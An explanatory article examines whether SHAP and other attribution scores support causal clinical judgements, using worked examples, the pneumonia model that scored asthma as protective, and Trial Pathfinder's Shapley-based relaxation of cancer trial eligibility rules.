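# Explainable machine learning in medicine: do attribution scores support clinicians' causal judgements?

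## What an attribution score says and what it leaves out

Doctors have long used clinical risk models, which are formulas that estimate the probability that a patient has or will develop a disease from facts such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. With SCORE-2, for example, a cardiologist can estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from age, smoking status, systolic blood pressure and cholesterol.

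Machine learning produces such models from the records of past patients. During training, a program adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. This requires no causal knowledge, as Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*. An input is useful if it helps to predict the outcome, whether it causes the disease, results from it or merely accompanies it.

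Many of these models are hard to read. In a linear model, the coefficient of blood pressure shows how much each extra unit adds to the prediction. A neural network, or a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, performs too many operations to be read this way. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, concluded that a complex model needs a second, simpler model to explain it. Such explanations are called post hoc because a program computes them after training, without changing the prediction model. The alternative is to train a readable model, such as a short decision tree, but complex models often predict better on large datasets.

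Post hoc explanations in medicine usually consist of attribution scores, numbers that measure each input's share in a prediction or in a model's predictions overall. The most common way to compute them is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced. For X-rays and other images, the scores usually take the form of a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the prediction. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies in which clinicians evaluated the explanations of a decision-support system. More than 80% of the studies used post hoc explanations. SHAP appeared in twelve studies. Class activation maps, a popular type of heat map, appeared in four, plus a fifth that combined them with another method. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025) also found SHAP to be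 the most frequent method among the 62 studies they covered in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Both counts cover published research, and the methods used on hospital wards may differ.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

A SHAP display shows a clinician a short sum. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average patient has a risk of 10% and the patient at hand has a risk of 15%. SHAP might attribute 2 percentage points to age, 4 to blood pressure and minus 1 to current medication, which add up to the 5-point difference.

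The method behind the sum comes from game theory. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The employees arrive one at a time, and each arrival changes the profit by an amount that depends on who is already there. An employee's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order of arrival. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the employees and its prediction as the profit.

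Most models need a number in every field, so the program computing the attribution scores has to substitute a value for any input it treats as absent. The simplest choice is to take that value from a baseline, which is a reference patient or population that the program compares the patient with.

Suppose a model uses blood pressure and lactate to predict the risk that a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when, for example, the tissues receive too little oxygen. For a reference patient with normal values for both, the model predicts a 10% risk. For the patient being assessed, who has high lactate and low blood pressure, it predicts 40%. The program also runs the model on two combinations of the two patients' values. The predicted risk is 20% with high lactate and normal blood pressure, and 16% with normal lactate and low blood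 pressure.

Two inputs can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Blood pressure first | 40 − 16 = 24 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17 | 13 |

The scores are 17 and 13 points. They sum to 30, which is exactly the distance from 10% to 40%.

For any number of inputs the calculation is

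$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs without input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ have the patient's own values. The term in square brackets is how much input $i$ changes the prediction when it joins $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, lactate joins an empty group in half of the orders and joins blood pressure in the other half, so $\phi_{\text{lactate}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(20-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40-16) = 17$.

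Lundberg and Lee argued for this way of averaging over others by proving that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties at once. First, the scores and the baseline prediction sum to the actual prediction. Second, an absent input gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score does not fall. This is a strong argument for using SHAP to divide a prediction among its inputs, but it applies only once somebody has decided how to fill in the absent inputs.

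The exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with each added input. Two inputs need four predictions, and thirty need more than a billion. Most software therefore approximates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular type of model. Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms for doing this.

### What the baseline changes

Suppose the doctor in the example instead compares the patient with others who have low blood pressure. The reference patient now has low blood pressure and normal lactate, and the baseline prediction is 16%. Lactate gets a score of 24 points, and blood pressure gets zero because both patients have low blood pressure. The model and the patient have not changed, so low blood pressure has dropped out of the explanation only because the doctor asked for a different comparison.

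A doctor may want this kind of comparison. Chen and colleagues give the example of comparing an older man's risk with that of other older men to find out what sets him apart. But if nobody has thought about the baseline, the scores can depend on how the developers coded the inputs. In another of their examples, a linear model uses height, weight and gender, and the baseline sets every input to zero. A man's gender gets a score of zero if men are coded as 0, but minus 10 in an equivalent model where men are coded as 1.

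To avoid depending on a single reference patient, programs commonly average the scores over many baselines from the data, using either a marginal or a conditional version. The marginal version draws replacement values without regard to the patient's other values, so it may run the model on combinations that hardly occur in real people. The conditional version draws only values that fit with those already present, which is more realistic but spreads credit among inputs that tend to go together. In a mortality model that did not use body mass index, conditional scores still gave it high importance because it goes along with arm circumference and blood pressure, which did influence the prediction. A score such as 17 points for lactate is therefore incomplete without its reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method involves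 such choices, and they want researchers to report the reference whenever they publish scores.

### Three questions about lactate

Even with a sensible baseline that everyone knows, readers can take the 17 points as the answer to quite different questions. One is how the prediction is divided among the inputs. SHAP is designed to calculate this division, and it attributes 17 of the 30 points to lactate.

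The model question is what the model would output if one input were different. If lactate is reset to its baseline value while blood pressure stays low, the prediction drops from 40% to 16%, a change of 24 points, whereas lactate's attribution score was 17 points.

The gap arises because the two inputs reinforce each other in this model. High lactate alone adds 10 points and low blood pressure alone adds 6, but together they add 30, so 14 points appear only when both are present. SHAP splits the 14 evenly, which gives lactate 17 points (10 + 7) and blood pressure 13 (6 + 7). Resetting lactate removes its own 10 points and the joint 14, for a total of 24. Resetting blood pressure instead would remove 20. These two effects add up to 44 points, more than the 30 available, so no set of scores that sums to the prediction could match both.

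If the two inputs had not reinforced each other, the model would have predicted 26% for the patient, and lactate's score and reset effect would both have been 10. The score and the reset effect are equal in any additive model, where each input contributes regardless of the others. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading scores can be when a model is not additive. In its example, a doctor uses a model for chronic heart disease that gives a patient aged 43 a negative score for age and a patient aged 53 a score of zero. These scores do not establish that the model would predict a higher risk for the younger patient if that patient were ten years older. For one model, the scores for age rose with age among a patient and the 50 most similar patients, but when the researchers varied only that patient's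 age, the prediction fell as age increased. This is probably because changing age also shifts the scores of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which a plot of the age scores does not show. Earlier work had already proved that attribution scores can fail on the model question much more generally.

Anyone with access to the model can check directly how an input affects its prediction by changing that input and running the model again. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend plots that do this across a range of values when a researcher wants to know how one variable affects predicted risk.

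The patient question is what would happen to the patient if someone intervened, for example by giving a treatment. This is usually the question that matters at the bedside, and neither the 17 points nor the 24 points measures the effect of an intervention. The 16% prediction is based on past patients with low blood pressure and normal lactate, many of whom presumably had enough oxygen reaching their tissues. If a patient's tissues lack oxygen, lowering the lactate reading with a drug does not by itself correct that, so the 16% prediction may not apply.

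Doctors have tried something close to this with dichloroacetate, a drug that lowers lactate in the blood. The review *Advances in the therapeutic applications of dichloroacetate as a metabolic regulator* describes a randomised trial in 252 adults whose blood had become acidic from lactate. In more than half of them, the cause was sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The input, lactate, fell by at least 20% in 83 of the 126 patients who received the drug, but survival did not improve. This does not prove that lactate is harmless. The patients may have been too ill for the change to matter, and Kimmoun, Novy and colleagues (2015), in *Hemodynamic consequences of severe lactic acidosis in shock states*, cite experiments in which the acidity itself weakens the heart. Still, they conclude that the essential treatment is to correct whatever is causing the lactate to build up.

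A treatment that restores the oxygen supply may lower lactate and save the patient. Another treatment could produce the same lactate value without restoring the oxygen supply, and a model that sees only lactate and blood pressure would then return the same prediction for both. We therefore can't say how lowering lactate would affect the patient until someone specifies the intervention, although we can find out how it would affect the prediction by entering a new value. The term "interventional", which many researchers use for marginal scores, blurs this difference because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the intervention changes only the values inside the computer and nothing in the real world.

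### Confounding

Lactate is at least close to the process that endangers the patient. But an input that has no effect on the outcome can also get a high score because of confounding, which occurs when the input and the outcome share a cause that links them.

Carriero and colleagues showed this with a simulation, in which they knew the true causes in advance. In their simulated population, diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but insulin itself has no effect on the kidneys. The researchers trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients and left diabetes out of the inputs, as can easily happen with real records. The model predicted well in a separate set of 100,000 patients. In the SHAP plot, the insulin prescription had the strongest association with kidney disease of all the inputs. This described the model correctly, since an insulin prescription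 was a sign that a patient probably had diabetes. A doctor who stopped the insulin because of this result would have prevented no kidney disease and would probably have harmed the patients.

The same simulation showed that low and negative scores are no safer to interpret causally than high ones. Smoking caused kidney disease by raising blood pressure, but it was scored as the least important input because it added little information once the model had blood pressure. Age raised the risk in the simulated population but lowered the risk predicted by the model, because all the patients were in hospital and both age and kidney disease made admission more likely. A young person in hospital was therefore more likely to have kidney disease than an old one, who might have been admitted for many other reasons.

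Recording the common cause and adding it to the inputs does not always cure confounding, though it probably would have in the insulin case. A business example in the documentation of the SHAP software shows how it can fail. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. Advertising had no effect on renewal, and the model had access to the real drivers behind the link. Advertising still received a positive score, because that one input summarised several of the real drivers and made for a simpler model. The writers, who include SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg, warn that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". Some clinical researchers attach a similar warning to their own results. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning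 models*, a study that predicts live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a high score for embryo quality is no evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a birth.

An attribution score sometimes does track a causal effect. In the subscription example, the state of the economy affected renewals and was unrelated to every other driver, measured or unmeasured, and the model captured its effect well. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon in ordinary data and more common where the data contain an experiment. Inputs in hospital records are seldom independent, because doctors choose tests and treatments according to how ill they think the patient is. Causal variants of SHAP, such as *cc-Shapley* (2026), try to compensate for the lack of independence by using knowledge about what causes what.

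## The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

A project at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s produced the best-known case of a model that described its data correctly but would have misled doctors about treatment. Doctors who diagnose pneumonia have to decide whether to admit the patient or prescribe antibiotics to take at home. Hospital care costs far more, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) note in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that it is also less safe than staying at home for low-risk patients. The Pittsburgh team wanted a model to identify patients who did not need to be admitted.

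### Eight models trained on hospital patients

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of them had died in hospital. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs, including age, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. These included logistic regression (a linear model adapted to probabilities), a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules.

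The researchers took the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. When they took about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those had died, for every model. The eight error rates were so close that the researchers would have needed at least 27,000 cases to tell any of the other models apart from logistic regression. The clinicians on the project wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" patients to die. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tuned the rule-learning program to meet this target. One version classed 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, and 15 of them had died.

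All these patients had received hospital care, however, so the models could only learn to predict who was likely to survive with it, while the doctor needs to know who would survive at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this gap and assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but they considered this unethical because it would send some severely ill people home.

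### The asthma rule

One rule the program learned was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This rule doesn't appear in either of the two papers from the 1990s. The account comes from a 2015 paper by Caruana, who had worked on the original project, and colleagues. They explain that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. In the slides for a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

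This explanation is plausible, but none of these sources reports how many of the asthma patients went to intensive care. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, says only that researchers "suspect" earlier care as the reason. Patient selection may also have contributed. If doctors admitted people with asthma as a precaution, even when their pneumonia was mild, the asthma patients in the data would have been less ill from the start.

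The team had planned to test a model in a clinical trial, and the neural networks were the most accurate candidates. Caruana and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.86 for a neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. This measure is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap overstates the neural network's advantage, which was only about 0.02 on the data with the 14,199 patients. The larger gap matches the results in Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, which used a different set of 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. Logistic regression scored 0.77 in that study with 1,601 training cases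 but 0.83 with only 1,200, and the researchers suggest that their way of selecting variables may have caused the lower score.

The team nevertheless rejected the neural networks as too risky and used logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor could see the negative weight and change it. The team could have repaired the neural network too, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns nobody had thought to look for. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more intensive care, and a neural network could then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

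### How treatment turns a risk into a negative score

Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 15% would die without intensive care and 5% would die with it. Doctors know about the danger, so they give intensive care to every patient with asthma. A model trained on these patients predicts a 10% risk of death without asthma and 5% with it. If the baseline is a patient without asthma, the attribution score for asthma is minus 5 percentage points.

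The score describes the model exactly and, because the model is additive, also answers the model question. But the hospital is asking the patient question of what would happen if it sent this person home. The patient would have a 15% risk of death, three times the prediction, and no patient in the data shows this risk. If the hospital sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, all the asthma patients would go home, and 150 in every 1,000 of them would die instead of 50.

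The score depends on the doctors' habits as much as on the disease. If doctors gave intensive care to a randomly chosen share $p$ of the asthma patients, the death rate in the data would be $15 - 10p$ percent, and the score would be

$$(15 - 10p) - 10 = 5 - 10p$$

| Asthma patients given intensive care | Asthma patients who die | Score for asthma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | +5 |
| 30% | 12% | +2 |
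| 50% | 10% | 0 |
| All | 5% | −5 |

In every row, an asthma patient without intensive care has a risk 5 points higher than a patient without asthma. The second row may be the most dangerous in practice. A doctor who sees minus 5 will suspect an error, but plus 2 looks reasonable, although it is less than half the true figure. The advertising score in the simulation by Dillon and colleagues was hard to catch for the same reason, because it had the sign that a business would expect.

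Data on patients treated at home help only partly. In the 2005 study, doctors had treated 280 of the 686 test patients at home, and five of them had a severe outcome. The best model recommended home treatment for 394 patients, of whom also only five had a severe outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how they would have fared at home. They again assumed that the outcomes would have been the same, citing a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The trial is good evidence that such models can be safe on average when doctors make the final decision, but a small group, such as people with asthma, could still be harmed without this showing in the average.

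### An accurate model that doctors can read

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that was meant to be both accurate and readable. It is a generalised additive model with some pairs of inputs added:

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The left-hand side is the log odds of death, where $r$ is the predicted risk. On the right, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how much input $x_j$ adds to the log odds at each of its values. In logistic regression these curves are straight lines, but here they can take any shape. The last sum covers ten pairs of inputs that act together, such as age and cancer. A risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.20, and adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the example above, having asthma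 would lower the log odds by 0.75, which takes the risk from 10% to 5%.

A doctor can see every term on a plot, so the model needs no post hoc explanation. The researchers shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients. If an input is in none of the pairs, its curve then gives exactly its Shapley value on the log-odds scale, with the training patients as the baseline. This readability did not reduce accuracy. The model's area under the curve was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees.

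The new model also assigned asthma a negative contribution, which the paper shows as a graph. Other graphs also reflected doctors' decisions. Predicted risk was lower for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

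### Editing the asthma term

They propose having experts inspect the terms and correct those that could harm patients. For asthma, they suggest either setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors reshape the curves on a screen without writing code.

In the worked example, setting the term to zero raises the prediction for an asthma patient from 5% to 10%, which is closer to the 15% risk at home but still too low. To reach 15%, the doctor would have to change the term from −0.75 to about +0.46. The doctor can't get this number from the hospital's records, because the hospital never sent an asthma patient home. The doctor can't use the records to confirm the edit either. The corrected model predicts 15% for a group in which only 5% died, so its measured accuracy falls. GAM Changer recalculates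 the model's accuracy after every edit, which may reveal a careless change, but it would also show a drop in accuracy after a correct edit like this one.

The right correction also depends on why the asthma patients survived. If intensive care saved them, their risk at home would be much higher than the model predicts. If doctors had admitted them with milder pneumonia, part of the lower risk would remain at home. A doctor who knows only that the negative sign looks odd can't choose between these corrections.

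Other terms are harder to explain convincingly. The 2015 paper's "history of chest pain" appears to be the input that the 1997 paper lists as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing. This can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself, so an explanation that fits patients with a long history of heart trouble may not apply. Predicted risk also jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues thought that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump might be an artefact of the model. An earlier paper on the editing tool, *GAM Changer* (2021), shows how a user can replace the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, but notes that only further causal analysis could establish the true effect of age. Smoothing the jump does no harm if it is an artefact, but it hides a real danger to the oldest patients if the jump exists because they receive less care.

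Editing a model can sometimes be justified even when the cause of a pattern is unknown. Wang and colleagues describe a model, trained on data from 26,564 children, that predicts who should be treated for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F (39.4 to 40°C), perhaps because doctors first waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. A physician on the team flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk, and said of such edits, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." This is reasonable where missing a sick child is far worse than treating a healthy one. The argument is weaker for the pneumonia model, which was meant to spare low-risk patients a hospital stay.

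Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the core problem was what the model had been trained to predict, not the asthma term. It predicted survival with hospital care, but its users wanted to know about survival without it. Lasko and colleagues criticise the 2015 paper for changing the terms that looked counterintuitive instead of pointing out that the assumption behind the original project had failed. This criticism is largely right, because if the model predicts the wrong outcome, the terms that look sensible are as doubtful as the odd ones. But they also credit the readable model with revealing the problem.

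Caruana's own position moved close to theirs. According to the 2017 slides, the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before a hospital uses it for admissions. Editing the negative asthma term would worsen an insurer's forecast of deaths under the usual care. Carriero and colleagues likewise warn that a sign opposite to the causal effect does not show that a prediction model is working badly. The slides also advise keeping suspect inputs in the model, probably because if a team removes asthma and retrains, related inputs such as wheezing can take over part of the pattern, where a doctor is less likely to recognise it.

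Checking a model by hand also becomes impractical as the model grows. The second model in the 2015 paper predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days and has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the six largest terms for each of three patients. They also mention that 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year lowered the predicted risk. Many of these patients were on dialysis and came to the hospital once or twice a week. A doctor who knows this would not conclude that they are healthier, but somebody would need comparable knowledge to check each of the other terms.

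## Trial Pathfinder: using Shapley values to relax entry rules for lung cancer trials

The records used to build the pneumonia model showed only how patients fared under the care their doctors had chosen. Researchers who design cancer trials face the same limit when they ask how a drug would work in patients they usually turn away. Every trial has entry rules, also called eligibility criteria, which admit only patients with, for example, a certain disease stage, treatment history and range of blood values. These rules are meant to protect frail patients from the side effects of an unproven drug, but they also exclude many people who will later take it.

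In Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), a news article from the university's AI institute, Stanford data scientist James Zou says that trial designers sometimes copied entry rules from earlier studies. The article also reports that almost 90% of trials in advanced lung cancer missed their recruitment deadlines. According to The Stanford Daily's *New AI model could make clinical trials more inclusive* (2021), only 30% of the patients who received the drugs in ordinary care would have qualified for the corresponding trials. Zou told the Daily that strict limits on laboratory values exclude many women and older patients.

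Zou's group and the drug company Genentech built a program, Trial Pathfinder, to find out which entry rules a trial could drop. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) applied it to the records of 61,094 patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. The program uses Shapley values to divide the result of a whole trial among its entry rules, whereas SHAP divides one patient's prediction among that patient's features.

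### Emulating a trial from patient records

Trial Pathfinder depends on trial emulation, which means imitating a randomised trial with records from ordinary care. The records came from Flatiron Health, a company that collects them from about 280 American cancer clinics.

An emulation begins by turning each entry rule into a check that a computer can run on patient records. This works for only some of the rules, because clinics don't record everything a trial would measure. The program then finds the patients who passed the checks and took one of the two treatments the trial compared, and follows them from the start of treatment. Finally, it calculates the hazard ratio, which is the death rate among patients on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. A hazard ratio of 0.80 means that patients on the new drug died at 80% of the rate of the others, so a lower ratio favors the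 drug.

A real trial assigns the new drug at random, but the doctors in the records chose who got it and may have given it mostly to fitter patients. Suppose that 100 fit and 100 frail patients have the same cancer, and that doctors give a new drug to 80 of the fit and 20 of the frail. The drug has no effect, so 20% of the fit and 60% of the frail die within a year, whichever treatment they get. Among the 100 patients on the drug, 28 die (16 fit and 12 frail), compared with 52 of the 100 on the old treatment, so the drug seems to cut deaths almost by half. Emulations usually correct for this bias by weighting.

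Weighting counts each patient as 1 divided by the probability that a patient of that kind would receive the treatment they got. A fit patient on the new drug had an 80% chance of receiving it, so they count as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. A frail patient on the drug had a 20% chance, so they count as 1/0.2 = 5 patients. After weighting, both treatment groups represent 100 fit and 100 frail patients and have a death rate of 40%, so the false benefit disappears.

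The correction works only for differences that appear in the records. Doctors usually grade a cancer patient's fitness on the ECOG scale, where 0 means fully active and higher grades mean worse fitness. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (Orcutt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of the Flatiron data, in which 53% of the 68,483 lung cancer patients had no recorded grade at diagnosis. If doctors saw frailty that was missing from the database, some of the false benefit stays in the hazard ratio.

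### Sharing out a hazard ratio among the rules

Trial Pathfinder repeats the emulation with different subsets of the entry rules. It scores each rule with the SHAP formula, replacing the inputs with rules and the prediction $v(S)$ with the hazard ratio among patients who satisfy every rule in $S$. A negative score means applying the rule lowers the hazard ratio on average, which makes the drug look more effective. The program keeps rules with negative scores and proposes dropping the rest.

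Using Shapley values this way avoids one difficulty with SHAP, which is having to choose substitute values for absent inputs. When a rule is absent, the program doesn't apply it, so no substitute is needed. Every subset of rules selects a group of real patients, and the natural baseline is everyone who took either treatment.

A score near zero may mean that the patients a rule excludes respond to the drug much as others do, or that the rule excludes hardly anyone. A rule that excludes one patient in a hundred can barely change the hazard ratio, even if the drug is dangerous for the patients it excludes.

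### A larger pool and a lower hazard ratio

Many common rules, including several limits on laboratory values, had scores close to zero. When Liu and colleagues used the scores to broaden the restrictive rules, on average the number of eligible patients more than doubled and the hazard ratio for overall survival fell by 0.05. They concluded that many patients the original trials would have rejected could benefit from the treatments.

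Reviews have not always reported the direction of this change correctly. Ismail, Al-Zoubi and colleagues (2023), in *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, write that hazard ratios "increased a mere 0.05", while *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* correctly describes a reduction. An increase would mean that easier recruitment came with a slightly weaker treatment effect. A decrease means that the drugs looked at least as good in the wider group, which makes the result attractive to drug companies. It doesn't mean that the newly eligible patients lived longer than the others, since a hazard ratio compares patients on one treatment with similar patients on another.

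A hazard ratio for survival also doesn't capture non-fatal side effects. The team therefore looked at 22 earlier cancer trials with more than 11,500 participants. Stanford HAI reports that patients withdrew because of side effects at nearly the same rate whether a trial had strict or loose rules. This is reassuring about rules within the range these trials used, but it can't show what would happen to patients whom all 22 trials excluded. A count of withdrawals may also miss rare but serious harm.

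More direct evidence comes from a trial that waived its entry rules for some participants. Participants with waivers had similar rates of benefit and of adverse events to those without, according to a press release from the American Association for Cancer Research, *Patients Receiving Protocol Exceptions to Participate in Targeted Therapy Trial*. Doctors presumably asked for waivers for patients they expected to cope, so the finding may not hold for everyone a looser rule would admit.

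### How a score of zero can hide an effect

Because a Shapley value is an average, large effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a trial has two entry rules, A and B, and emulation gives these hazard ratios:

| Rules applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.85 |
| B only | 0.75 |
| A and B | 0.70 |

On its own, rule A raises the hazard ratio by 0.05. Added to rule B, it lowers the ratio by 0.05. Its score is

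$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.85-0.80) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70-0.75) = 0$$

Rule B scores −0.10, so the two scores correctly add up to the change from 0.80 to 0.70. Trial Pathfinder would keep B and drop A. The trial currently applies both rules, so dropping A raises its hazard ratio from 0.70 to 0.75, even though A's score of zero makes the rule seem to have no effect.

The designer wants to know what would happen if one rule were removed from the full set. This is the model question again, applied to an emulated trial instead of a prediction. Only the second of the two differences in the formula measures this effect. The first is for a trial that applies rule A alone, which nobody is planning to run. With twenty rules, the designer still needs only one difference, but the score averages more than half a million.

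This weakness matters less here than it might, because the researchers could check a relaxed set of rules directly. Emulating the trial with rule B alone gives 0.75, which shows the loss. The average fall of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues report comes from the same kind of check, which compares the hazard ratios under the relaxed and original rules. It would hold even if the scores that suggested the relaxed rules were misleading. The claim about individual rules, however, does depend on the scores. A designer who wants to know whether a particular blood test matters would be safer removing that rule from the full set and rerunning the emulation.

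Newer software, *TRIALMAP* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), evaluates whole sets of rules from the start. It generates alternative sets by relaxing selected rules and emulates the trial under each one. It then compares the sets on six measures, including efficacy, safety and ease of recruitment, and identifies those that no other set beats on every measure. In 15 cancer trials, the original rules admitted only 18% to 43% of the patients in the Flatiron data. Some relaxed designs admitted more people without changing the estimated treatment effect.

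### When the emulation disagrees with the trial

A direct check shows what the emulated hazard ratio would be under different entry rules. How well it predicts what would happen to patients in a real trial with those rules depends on the quality of the emulation. One way to test an emulation is to run it with the original rules and compare the result with the published trial.

Sometimes a trial and its emulation agree closely. The lung cancer trial FLAURA had a hazard ratio of 0.63, and *TRIALSCOPE* (2023) emulated it using records from another source, the Providence health system, and obtained 0.61. In other cases the emulation misses the effect. *Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) describes an emulation of DAPA-HF, the trial that established dapagliflozin as a treatment for heart failure. The emulated hazard ratio was 1.681, which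 points towards harm, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers then derived new entry rules from the same records.

The most thorough test of Trial Pathfinder's method concerns multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024), a study funded by the drug company Sanofi, emulated nine completed trials in patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. The outcome was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died. The researchers used two databases of American health records, with 6,915 patients from Flatiron and 13,982 from Optum. Each trial had 26 to 58 entry rules, of which the researchers could check only 14 to 20 in the Flatiron data.

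To make the method more cautious, they also recalculated every score on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to see how much it varied, and they made no recommendation about rules that excluded fewer than 5% of patients. They proposed dropping any other rule whose score was −0.01 or higher, a slightly more lenient cut-off than the original zero.

The gains were much smaller than in lung cancer. In the Flatiron data, the method removed two rules per trial on average, which added 47 patients, or about a fifth. The hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.12. But many of the emulations had not reproduced the trials in the first place, as five of the nine show:

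| Trial | Published hazard ratio | Emulated, original rules | Emulated, relaxed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASTOR | 0.39 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| ELOQUENT-2 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 1.38 |
| NIMBUS | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| POLLUX | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| APOLLO | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The researchers count three of the nine trials as reproduced in the Flatiron emulations and one in the Optum emulations. This count is generous, because under the original rules the 95% confidence interval of every Flatiron emulation includes 1, so none clearly shows that the drug works. In ELOQUENT-2, the relaxed rules improve the hazard ratio, but it stays on the wrong side of 1.

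The results from the two databases also supported different changes to the rules. The Optum results supported dropping the exclusions for HIV, heart problems and chronic lung disease, but the results for all three were inconclusive in the Flatiron data, which often lack a patient's earlier medical history. The Flatiron results supported keeping the limit on ECOG grade in eight of nine trials, but Optum had no ECOG grades. Missing values probably affected the scores too. About 40% of the Flatiron patients had no ECOG grade and between 13% and 34% lacked a given laboratory value, and the researchers treated these patients as eligible. A rule can't exclude patients whose values are missing, so its score may be close to zero for that reason alone.

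The scores depend only on differences between hazard ratios, so the program could keep and drop the correct rules even if the emulated hazard ratios were wrong. If confounding multiplied every hazard ratio by the same factor, it would multiply every score by that factor too, and no score would change sign.

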